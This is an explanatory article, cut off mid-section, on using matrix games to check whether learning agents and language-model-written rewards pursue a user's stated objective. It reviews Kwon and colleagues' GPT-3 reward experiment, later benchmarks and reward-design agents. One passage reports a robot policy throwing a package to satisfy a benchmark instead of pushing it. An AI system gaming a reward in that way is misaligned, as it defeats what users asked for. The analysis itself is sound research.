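# Matrix games as a test of whether learning agents pursue a stated objective

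## What is a matrix game, and how can it show whether an agent pursues an objective?

In a matrix game, all players choose an action at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Game theorists also call this a normal-form or strategic-form game. With two players and two actions each, the table has four cells, one for each possible outcome. Social scientists and biologists have used such tables for decades, mostly to study situations in which both players do badly if each acts in their own interest.

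People who build learning software also use matrix games to check whether an agent does what its user asked for. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to maximize a number called its reward, and a person has to decide what earns reward. Suppose a user wants the two players' combined payoff to be as large as possible, and somebody turns that wish into a reward and trains the agent on it. In most tasks, it takes a good deal of judgement to decide whether the trained agent did what the user asked, but in a matrix game anyone can find the cell where the agent ended up and check whether any other cell has a larger combined payoff.

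### Four small games

The best-known matrix game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) introduces it through two robbers whom the police hold apart, each of whom may confess or keep silent. A lone confessor walks free while the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both keep silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and yet two confessions leave each of them worse off than two silences. By convention silence is "cooperate" and confession is "defect". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave the game these payoffs, with Row's number first and Column's second:

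| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Swerving counts as cooperating. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used this version:

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
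|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The examples from here on use these two tables with the same numbers. The games differ in what a player earns by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. In Chicken, it earns one point more against a cooperator (3 instead of 2) but one point less against a defector (0 instead of 1).

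Two other games are common. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version Leibo and colleagues give, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Typically, if they meet, the one who prefers that place gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they miss each other, both get 0.

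Leibo and colleagues sort the reasons for defecting into greed and fear. In Chicken a player may defect out of greed, in the Stag Hunt out of fear that the partner won't cooperate, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma out of both. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures greed as what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear as what a player gains by defecting against a defector. Both equal 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. In the Chicken table, greed is 1 and fear is −1.

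In that Chicken table, mutual cooperation and one-sided defection both yield a total of 4. The game therefore narrowly misses Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, which requires mutual cooperation to yield the larger total. Their own Chicken table (3, 3; 1, 4; 4, 1; 0, 0) meets this requirement, with totals of 6 and 5. Because of the tie, the cells for mutual cooperation and one-sided defection all count as correct when a user asks for the largest total.

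### Equilibrium and efficiency

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined what is now called a Nash equilibrium. It is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The equilibria of a small table can be found by checking each cell. A cell is an equilibrium if Row would not gain by moving to the other row and Column would not gain by moving to the other column. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only 1, 1 is an equilibrium. Either player can gain a point by defecting from 3, 3, and the exploited player can gain a point by defecting from 0, 4 or 4, 0. In Chicken, the equilibria are 1, 3 and 3, 1, the two cells in which exactly one driver swerves. The Stag Hunt also has two (both hunt stag, both hunt hare), as does the Battle of the Sexes.

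Players may also choose their actions at random, which is called playing a mixed strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Chicken has a mixed equilibrium in addition to the two above. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row expects 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from cooperating and 3*q* from defecting. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, and by symmetry the same is true for Column. So if both drivers toss a fair coin to decide whether to swerve, neither can do better by changing their own odds. They crash a quarter of the time, and each expects 1.5, which is less than the 2 each would get if both swerved.

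An equilibrium need not be good for any player. The usual minimal test of whether an outcome is good is Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (0, 4) is Pareto-optimal even though Row gets 0, because Column would get less in every other cell. The only cell that fails the test is (1, 1), since both players would do better at (3, 3), yet (1, 1) is the game's only equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND researchers usually credited with discovering the game, apparently took it as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

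### Playing once and playing many times

In a one-shot game, the players choose once and receive their payoffs. In a repeated game, they play many rounds with the same payoff table and can react to what happened earlier, so defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds.

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, and the two did not defect every time. Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, replied that this was no evidence about how rational players should act in a one-shot version. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he also described a strategy now called GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. He noted that two players using it are in equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

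Let *p* be the probability that another round follows. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates against GRIM gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects from now on gets 4 once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/3 or more. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so repetition adds stable outcomes without removing the bad one. If both players know which round is the last, the textbook argument is that they will defect in that round, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, so they will defect there as well, and so on back to the first round.

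Repeating a game gives a learning agent earlier moves to respond to, which a one-shot game does not. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent's input at every round is both players' actions in the previous round, which is enough to learn a rule such as copying the other player's last move.

### Payoff and reward

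Reinforcement learning needs only a little machinery in games this small. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate *Q*(*a*) of how much reward each action *a* brings. After trying an action and receiving reward *r*, the agent updates

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α[*r* − *Q*(*a*)]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries one at random so as not to miss something better. (In longer tasks the formula has a further term for the reward that the agent can expect later on. A one-shot game has no later.) Other learners are simpler still. The agents in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* each have a single adjustable number θ and cooperate with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), so that learning amounts to nudging θ up or down.

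Nothing in the update rule requires *r* to be the payoff in the table. The payoff belongs to the game. The reward is whatever number the designer feeds to the learner. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and a user whose stated objective is the largest total. Here are three rewards that a designer might give to Row:

| Cell | Row's own payoff | Sum of both payoffs | 1 if the cell satisfies the objective, else 0 |
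|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The user had the cell (3, 3) in mind, and it scores highest under both the sum and the yes-or-no reward. Row's own payoff is highest in (4, 0), so an agent that learns perfectly from that reward will work against the user's request, and improving the learning algorithm would not help.

It also matters who does the learning. A joint controller is a single learner that picks the cell by choosing both Row's action and Column's action. Independent learners each pick only their own action and train on their own reward. As Leibo and colleagues put it, each treats the other as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the other is learning too.

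### Four objectives and the cells that satisfy them

Kwon and colleagues chose four objectives that economists and philosophers have long used to judge outcomes:

- Total welfare: the sum of the players' payoffs is as large as possible.
- Equality: the players receive the same payoff.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the payoff of the worst-off player is as large as possible.
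- Pareto-optimality, as defined above.

Readers can check the four cells of each game against the definitions by hand in a minute or two. For comparison, the last row lists the equilibria in which no player randomises.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 3,3 | 2,2 and 1,3 and 3,1 |
| Equality | 3,3 and 1,1 | 2,2 and 0,0 |
| Rawlsian fairness | 3,3 | 2,2 |
| Pareto-optimality | 3,3 and 0,4 and 4,0 | 2,2 and 1,3 and 3,1 |
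| Nash equilibrium | 1,1 | 1,3 and 3,1 |

The strangest entry is probably 0, 0 under equality in Chicken. Both drivers crash and get nothing, so the outcome is perfectly equal. If a user asks for equality, an agent that steers every game into that cell has done what the user asked. The test measures whether behaviour fits the stated objective, but it can't show whether the objective was sensible.

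In Chicken, three cells maximise total welfare because of the tie noted earlier. With the Chicken payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, only mutual cooperation does. A one-point change in the payoffs is enough to change the right answer, so a system that has only memorised "in Chicken, the best total comes from both swerving" will be right about their table but miss two of the three correct cells in the first.

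Together, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken can distinguish all four objectives, at least in theory, but neither game can do so alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, total welfare and Rawlsian fairness both select the same single cell, so no behaviour there could distinguish an agent trained for one from an agent trained for the other. Chicken distinguishes those two objectives, but not total welfare from Pareto-optimality.

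Mutual cooperation satisfies every objective in both games, so an agent that always cooperates with a cooperating partner would get full marks on all four objectives without responding to any of them. The final outcome is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Finding out whether a reward expresses equality rather than something else requires checking how it scores all four cells, including those where the agent never ends up. Scores also need a baseline, because a joint controller that picks a Chicken cell at random satisfies total welfare three times in four and Rawlsian fairness one time in four.

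### Why researchers use so small a test

A matrix game is useful as a test because a researcher can list every outcome and compute the correct answer before any agent trains. Kwon and colleagues point out that in practice nobody has access to a user's true reward function, which is what they are trying to approximate. With a payoff table and a definition of an objective such as Rawlsian fairness, they can write down the true reward and hold it back for scoring. The method also works for language models that answer in words. *GTAlign* (2025) uses one model to check another's analysis of a game against the actual set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and gives credit if the analysis names at least one correct action. This rule is lenient, and a stricter one might require all of the correct actions and no wrong ones, but both would use the same answer key.

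In larger environments, cooperation is not a single action that an agent either takes or doesn't. When Leibo and colleagues moved from tables to games on a grid, in which agents gather apples and can fire a beam at each other, they had to measure something continuous, such as how often an agent used the beam. They then had to choose cut-offs for what counted as cooperation and what as defection, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

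Matrix games also let a researcher distinguish pursuit of the user's objective from self-interested play. Kwon and colleagues go beyond equilibrium partly because users of an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma may well prefer that both players cooperate, which gives the largest total payoff but is not an equilibrium. If both agents cooperate in a one-shot game and receive 3, 3, self-interest based on the table's payoffs can't explain the result. Chicken is a poorer test because the outcome 3, 1 satisfies the total-welfare and Pareto-optimality objectives, but two selfish players might also reach it.

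*Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (2019) described benchmarks from game theory as becoming standard in research on multiple learning agents, and researchers still use them. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested a new learning method on repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, and on a more elaborate environment.

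### Three checks

In the earlier example, the user wants the largest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the intended outcome is 3, 3. If the agents end up at 1, 1 after training, something went wrong, and there are three places to look for the cause.

1. Does the reward match the objective? Compare the reward with the true objective cell by cell. If each agent trained on its own payoff, the reward never expressed the user's wish.
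2. Is the intended outcome stable? Ask whether either player, given the reward it actually receives, would gain by changing its own action. A reward can be faithful for one player and still leave 3, 3 exposed, if the other player goes on collecting its own payoff and earns 4 by defecting. (Changing the rewards can change the equilibria, so this check has to use the rewards and not the original table.)
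3. Do the learners reach it? An outcome can be stable without the agents ever arriving there. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both, but so is hunting hare, in the sense that neither hunter would leave it alone. With the payoffs given earlier, a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 2 from hare, so a little bad luck early in training could tip both towards hare.

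The checks can also fail when the final result is correct. A faulty reward for total welfare in Chicken might count only the 2, 2 cell as correct and leave out the other two correct cells. An agent trained on it will still end up in a correct cell.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a similar breakdown for people who each delegate their decisions to a machine. They separate failures of control, in which a machine does not act on its own user's preferences, from failures of cooperation, in which the machines work badly together. Either kind can arise because preferences differ (alignment) or because somebody isn't competent enough (capabilities). Their example has two self-driving cars. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beach road, but if both choose the same route, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach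 road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, the average would have been 4. Neither car has malfunctioned, and if the passengers' preferences match the cars', neither has disobeyed. Sourbut and colleagues show that even when every machine serves its own user perfectly, the loss to the users can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium.

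Their result doesn't fit the three checks exactly, because each of their users has their own payoff, whereas an objective such as equality concerns both players at once, and one user may hold it on behalf of everybody. The result is still a good reason not to stop after the first check.

The number of checks an experiment exercises depends on who learns. When a joint controller chooses both actions, no second player can deviate, and finding the best of four cells by trial and error is fairly easy. The result then depends almost entirely on the reward. Kwon and colleagues used this arrangement with a language model supplying the reward.

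## Can a language model turn a stated objective into a correct reward?

Kwon and colleagues wanted to spare users from writing a reward function by hand or labelling enough examples for a program to learn one. In their method, the user describes the objective in ordinary language and a language model judges whether an outcome satisfies it. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Users gave examples in two other tasks, an ultimatum game and a negotiation, but not in the matrix games, where the language model had to rely on its training to interpret a phrase like "Rawlsian fairness".

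The language model was GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). OpenAI has replaced it several times since 2023, so the scores below are out of date. The experiment's design matters more than the scores, because most of its gaps would remain if someone repeated the experiment with a better model.

### What GPT-3 had to do

The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes. The prompt listed a game's four outcomes as options A to D, without naming the game. In Chicken, for instance, option A was that both players take "action1" and each gets a reward of 2. The prompt continued with a question, such as which options give the greatest total welfare, followed by the phrase "Let's think step by step" and the opening words of a definition ("Total welfare is"). GPT-3 had to finish the definition and reason to an answer.

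Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 sixteen questions, one for each combination of four games and four objectives. A person read each reply and noted which cells GPT-3 had picked, since the replies varied too much in form for a simple program to read them. Those cells earned a reward of 1 and the others 0. To reduce the number of queries, the researchers collected the answers before training. The reward during training was therefore a stored list of four numbers, and GPT-3 was not queried again.

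The learner was a DQN, a kind of Q-learning that keeps its estimates in a neural network. The researchers trained it for 500 steps with each of three random seeds. They ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly identical between runs, so repeating the training probably tested the learner more than the labels.

In one comparison, the prompt left out the objective and asked which options the two players should select. In the other, the agent trained on the true reward, calculated from the payoff table.

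| Reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, objective stated | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3, no objective stated | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| True reward | | 1.0 |

When the objective was stated, agents were right every time for total welfare and equality, and 75% of the time for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. There were four games per objective, so 75% would be consistent with an agent failing in one of them.

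### Why the agents did better than their labels

An agent trained on labels with an accuracy of 0.61 reached an accuracy of 0.88. The difference is explained by how the two scores are calculated.

An answer that included any wrong cell got a labelling score of zero. Otherwise, the score was the answer's "accuracy", which seems to mean the share of the correct cells that GPT-3 had found. The chance figures in the paper's appendix fit this reading. The agent only has to end up in one correct cell. If GPT-3 names only one of Chicken's three Pareto-optimal cells, its answer scores one third, but the agent goes to the one rewarded cell and gets full marks.

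An agent can also reach a correct outcome when the label is wrong. If GPT-3 labels both 2, 2 and 0, 0 as the fair outcomes of Chicken in Rawls's sense, the label scores zero. But the agent then gets the same reward in both cells, so it may settle in either, one of which is correct.

So an agent can be accurate even when its reward is incomplete. The missing cells would matter if the agent couldn't reach the one GPT-3 named, because the reward wouldn't mark the other two as equally acceptable. The labelling score is better evidence of whether a language model can express an objective, and 0.61 isn't high. The rule in *GTAlign* allows wrong actions alongside a correct one, so the labelling scores from the two works aren't comparable.

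### How much of this is luck?

Averaged over the four objectives, a learner that picks a cell at random in Chicken scores 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 that agents scored when GPT-3 wasn't told the objective.

The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because 0.54 is an average over all four games and a random pick is most likely to be correct in Chicken. Kwon and colleagues give the payoffs only for Chicken. With the usual payoffs given earlier for the other three games, a random pick is correct in 29 of 64 cases, or 0.45.

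| Objective | Random cell, Chicken | Random cell, four games | Agent trained on GPT-3's labels | Random labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Rawlsian fairness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.078 |
| Pareto-optimality | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.172 |

The last column gives the paper's figures for the labelling accuracy of random answers. Without a stated objective, GPT-3 did about as badly as random answers. It often invented payoffs that weren't in the prompt, and its reasoning was incoherent.

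The result for Pareto-optimality is the weakest, because an agent that picked cells at random would get at least three of the four games right about 40% of the time, compared with 9% for Rawlsian fairness. Luck is a poor explanation of the results as a whole, since the same agent would get all four games right only 2% of the time for total welfare and 6% for equality. But sixteen questions are too few to conclude much from the differences between objectives.

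Kwon and colleagues tuned the wording of the prompt on the Battle of the Sexes until it gave accurate results, then kept the same structure for all four games. Four of the sixteen questions are about the Battle of the Sexes, so only the other twelve test the prompt on games that weren't used to tune it.

### A wrong definition of Rawlsian fairness

GPT-3 defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly. It described Rawlsian fairness as the "maxmin value of the game", the least a player could get if the other player maximises their own reward. The researchers call this partly correct. It resembles a concept from game theory, the payoff a player can guarantee no matter what the other does, but the user asked for Rawls's objective, which picks the outcome where the lower of the two players' rewards is highest.

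Confusing the Rawlsian objective with playing safe would do no harm in Chicken. Swerving guarantees a driver at least 1, while going straight risks 0, so two drivers who play safe both swerve and get 2 each, which is also the Rawlsian outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the confusion would leave both players worse off. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1, while cooperating risks 0, so two players who play safe both defect and get 1 each, whereas the Rawlsian outcome gives them 3 each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) draws the same contrast.

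The same work warns that a designer who asks for agents that "reach equilibrium" in the Prisoner's Dilemma has chosen the outcome with a total payoff of 2 over the one with a total payoff of 6, perhaps without noticing. A language model could write a reward that matches this request exactly, and the designer would still be unhappy with the result.

Kwon and colleagues attribute most of the labelling errors to GPT-3 misidentifying which cells met an objective. It could usually define the objective correctly.

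### Scrambled payoffs, and a single learner

To see whether the order of the options affected the answers, Kwon and colleagues also shuffled which actions led to which payoffs. Their scrambled Chicken looks like this:

| Scrambled Chicken | P2 takes action1 | P2 takes action2 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 takes action1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| P1 takes action2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the regular order, stating the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 points over the prompt without one. In the scrambled order it raised it by 36 points. (The overall averages, 0.61 and 0.19, differ by 42 points, which is halfway between, so they probably pool the two orders.)

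None of the four objectives depends on which actions lead to a cell. For example, the outcome with the largest total is the same pair of payoffs wherever it appears in the table. A program that used only the numbers would therefore have done just as well on the scrambled games. The researchers suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games with each action tied to its usual payoff, and that the scrambled versions were less familiar. If so, the 0.61 was partly due to memorization.

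Scrambling changes the problem that two self-interested players would face, but it didn't change what the learner in this experiment had to do. In the scrambled game, P1 does better with action1 whatever P2 does, and P2's best reply is action2, so the only equilibrium has payoffs 2, 2. In regular Chicken, the equilibria have payoffs 1, 3 and 3, 1.

The reason is that the learner was a joint controller. According to the paper's appendix, its actions were the four *joint* actions. It picked A, B, C or D, received the stored 1 or 0, and observed nothing else. It therefore only had to learn which of the four actions always gave a 1.

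An agent that reaches 3, 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore hasn't resisted a temptation to defect, because it had no separate payoff of its own. The experiment covers only the first of the three checks described earlier, whether the reward matches the objective. The perfect scores of agents with the true reward show little more than that the learner could find a rewarded action.

The objection doesn't affect the labelling results, which don't depend on any learner. The DQN adds almost nothing to the evidence on whether a language model can express an objective.

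### What newer models can do with a small table

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model. The recent evidence comes from related tasks: computing equilibria, choosing actions and dividing goods.

In February 2025, the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* reported that language models still had trouble identifying the best actions in classic matrix games. The suspicion about memory also has more support now than in 2023. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model was perfect on textbook games. When given unnamed tables of random numbers and asked for each player's equilibrium strategy, it succeeded on 34% of 2×2 tables, 18% of 3×3 tables and 2% of 5×5 tables, even though only one of four attempts had to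 come close to equilibrium. A crude rule, which has each player choose the single action with the best worst case, succeeded on 72% of the 2×2 tables. With three solved examples in the prompt, the model's success rate fell to 10%.

That sharp drop carries over only partly to the labelling task. The games were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every cell in such a game has the same total and is Pareto-optimal, so two of the four objectives can't distinguish one cell from another. Finding an equilibrium in these games often requires working out the right probabilities for a mixed strategy, which is harder than adding up four pairs of numbers. The model also had to answer in a strict data format. A larger model from the same family produced valid output only 8% of the time, so its reasoning can't be judged from its near-zero scores. After training on solved tables,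 the small model succeeded on every 2×2 game, so its size wasn't the obstacle.

The strongest models of 2026 would probably miss few of the sixteen questions from 2023, though this is a guess based on a different skill. *GENSTRAT* (2026) is a benchmark of 50 games, most of them far too large to write out as a small table. The researchers solved 27 and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The frontier models broke even with it. In 99% of its choices, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked an action at least as good as any alternative. Most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest third of the games. A model that can do this should have no trouble finding the largest of four sums.

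It is less certain whether a model uses the user's objective when it answers. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a version of matching pennies in which one player has a very large prize in one cell. The researchers examined ten replies from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the other player's role. In seven, the model stated that player's equilibrium probabilities correctly. But in all ten it chose the same action, and the reason it gave was the two players' joint earnings rather than that player's own.

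*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences of this kind between models. It contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, each built on one of six 2×2 games. The researchers scored each of fifteen models by how often its choices led to the largest total payoff. The average score was 0.61, the same as GPT-3's labelling score, but the two scores measure different things.

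| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

In the Coordination game, both players want to match, so neither gains by refusing to. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.92 there and 0.09 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Poor arithmetic can't easily explain that gap. It seems much more likely that the model recommends what is best for the player it is advising, which is reasonable if no one has asked for anything else.

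These scores therefore don't measure how well the models would label outcomes, but they do suggest that one part of the 2023 experiment would come out differently today. Without a stated objective, GPT-3 answered more or less at random. A current model would more likely answer consistently by its own standard, which would depend on the model. A user who was vague about the objective might never notice that the model had applied its own standard, because the reward would look consistent.

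Vagueness is a particular problem with the word "fair". In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to divide goods between people, with no game involved. In one example, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | 80, 40 | Total welfare |
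| good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Rawlsian fairness |
| good 3 | good 1 | 35, 35 | Equality |

The equal division throws good 2 away and leaves both people worse off than the Rawlsian one does. One could defend any of the three as fair. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest division, the models rarely produced the most equal one, though people often prefer it. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured equality when they had to choose from a menu of divisions. The form of the question seemed to change which notion of fairness their answers followed. The models also did not reliably satisfy a particular notion of fairness when the prompt gave them a persona who cared about it.

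These models are from 2024, and dividing six goods is harder than inspecting four cells. Still, the finding bears directly on the 2023 design, which used a multiple-choice layout that Kwon and colleagues had noticed improved the answers. A reward that depends on the prompt's layout is fragile, and a user who means "make the worst-off player's payoff as large as possible" is better off writing that than "fair".

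### Writing the reward as code

In most recent work, a language model writes a reward function as code, and the code then scores what the agent does. Earlier work asked the model to judge each outcome itself.

For three of the four objectives, the code would be a single line. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the players' payoffs, the reward is *p*₁ + *p*₂ for total welfare, min(*p*₁, *p*₂) for Rawlsian fairness and −|*p*₁ − *p*₂| for equality. Pareto-optimality takes more code because whether a cell qualifies depends on the other cells as well as its own payoffs. A correct line works for every payoff table, scrambled or not, so the language model can no longer miscount. But if GPT-3 had put its mistaken idea of Rawlsian fairness into code, the mistake would have affected every game. A user could catch that mistake more easily by reading one line of code than by checking many yes-or-no verdicts.

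Reward code written by a language model first has to run. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) found that code written without examples often contained syntax errors or referred to variables that don't exist. Its method generates several candidates and filters out the invalid ones. Gao (2026), in *RF-Agent*, goes further by running a tree search over candidate reward functions on 17 control tasks.

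*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong even when the reward code runs without errors. It builds on Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model proposes reward functions, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the best one using training statistics. The Reward Design Agent also uses recordings of the trained agents' behavior. GPT-5 splits the user's instruction into steps and writes candidate rewards. After an agent has trained on each candidate, GPT-5 scores every step from the recordings, describes what went wrong and rewrites the code. This continues for five rounds.

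In one task, a simulated humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package, which the benchmark counted as a success because the package reached the target. Early in the Reward Design Agent's search, its robot delivered the package every time but leaned on it with its torso, and scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact in the recordings and changed the code to reward pushing only when both hands touched the package. The score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

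Across 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the two systems were close, and both beat rewards that people had written by hand:

| 12 tabletop tasks | Follows the instruction | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Detailed reward written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Reward for success only | 0.28 | 0.17 |

On four harder tasks with the humanoid, the Reward Design Agent scored higher on following the instruction (0.70 versus 0.47) but lower on completing the task (0.42 versus 0.52).

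The 0.95 here is not an improvement on GPT-3's 0.61, because the two scores are measured differently. In a matrix game, the correct cells follow from the payoff table. The robot tasks have no equivalent set of correct answers, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate videos from 1 to 5 on how well the robot followed the instruction. The Reward Design Agent selects its rewards using one OpenAI model's judgements of recordings, and another OpenAI model then grades it on recordings. Eureka does not optimise for such judgements. Part of the gap between the Reward Design Agent and Eureka could therefore come from biases that the two OpenAI models share, though anyone can see that the thrown package is a failure.

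The method also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs a full training run. Each round tests four candidates on the tabletop tasks and eight on the humanoid ones. In a separate test, cutting the candidates from eight to one lowered the instruction score from 0.84 to 0.46, so trying many rewards and keeping the best accounts for much of the quality. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, got their reward from one question per game and objective.

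All of these robot tasks have a single learner. Some researchers also want to use generated rewards for groups of agents. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) is about teams of cooperating learners. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people will soon describe how several agents should behave and leave the code to a language model. It offers the sentence "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" as more expressive than any single number. That may be true, but the paper doesn't test it, and each robot still has to train on a number. With several learners, the code must also specify which reward each one receives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "Maximise total welfare" means increasing the sum of the payoffs, but it leaves open whether both players should train on that sum or only the user's player.

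## If the reward is right, is the intended outcome stable?

To see which outcomes are stable for independent learners, write their rewards into a new table and look for its equilibria cell by cell.

The simplest arrangement gives both players the same reward. A cell with the highest shared reward is then always an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by leaving it. So if the shared reward matches the objective, the intended outcome is stable, but other outcomes may be stable too.

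### Rewarding both players for the same outcome

Take Chicken, and give both drivers 1 in every cell that satisfies the objective and 0 in every other cell.

| Cell of Chicken | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1, equilibrium | 1, equilibrium | 1, equilibrium |
| 1, 3 and 3, 1 | 1, equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, equilibrium | 0, weak equilibrium |

When the objective is total welfare, only the three cells that satisfy it are equilibria, as a user would hope. The crash is not an equilibrium because either driver could have raised the reward from 0 to 1 by swerving. Pareto-optimality gives the same result because the same three cells satisfy it.

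Under equality, the crash is as stable as mutual swerving, because a driver who swerves alone makes the outcome unequal and loses the reward. Lowering the reward for a crash from 1 to, say, 0.5 doesn't help, because swerving alone still earns 0. The reward for a one-sided swerve has to exceed the reward for a crash. One reward that does this, though it's a different objective from equality, is the total payoff minus *k* times the gap between the two payoffs. That gives 4 when both swerve, 4 − 2*k* when one does and 0 when neither does, so for any *k* between 0 and 2, swerving is better whatever the other driver does.

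Rawlsian fairness has a subtler problem. The drivers get a reward only at 2, 2. If one driver swerves from the crash at 0, 0, the outcome becomes 1, 3 or 3, 1, and the reward is still 0. Neither driver gains or loses by swerving alone, so the crash is an equilibrium, but only a weak one. The yes-or-no reward is the same in both cases, even though the worst-off driver gets 1 after a one-sided swerve and 0 after a crash. Rewarding both drivers with the lower of the two payoffs restores this difference. The reward is then 2 if both swerve, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so the crash is no longer an equilibrium.

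The same repair backfires in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the lower of the two payoffs is 3 when both players cooperate, 0 when only one defects and 1 when both defect. If both are defecting and one switches to cooperating, the shared reward falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection was a weak equilibrium under the yes-or-no reward, and the more informative reward makes it a strict one.

For total welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a graded reward is clearly better. Give each player the sum of both payoffs:

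| Shared reward: the sum | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Row defects | 4 | 2 |

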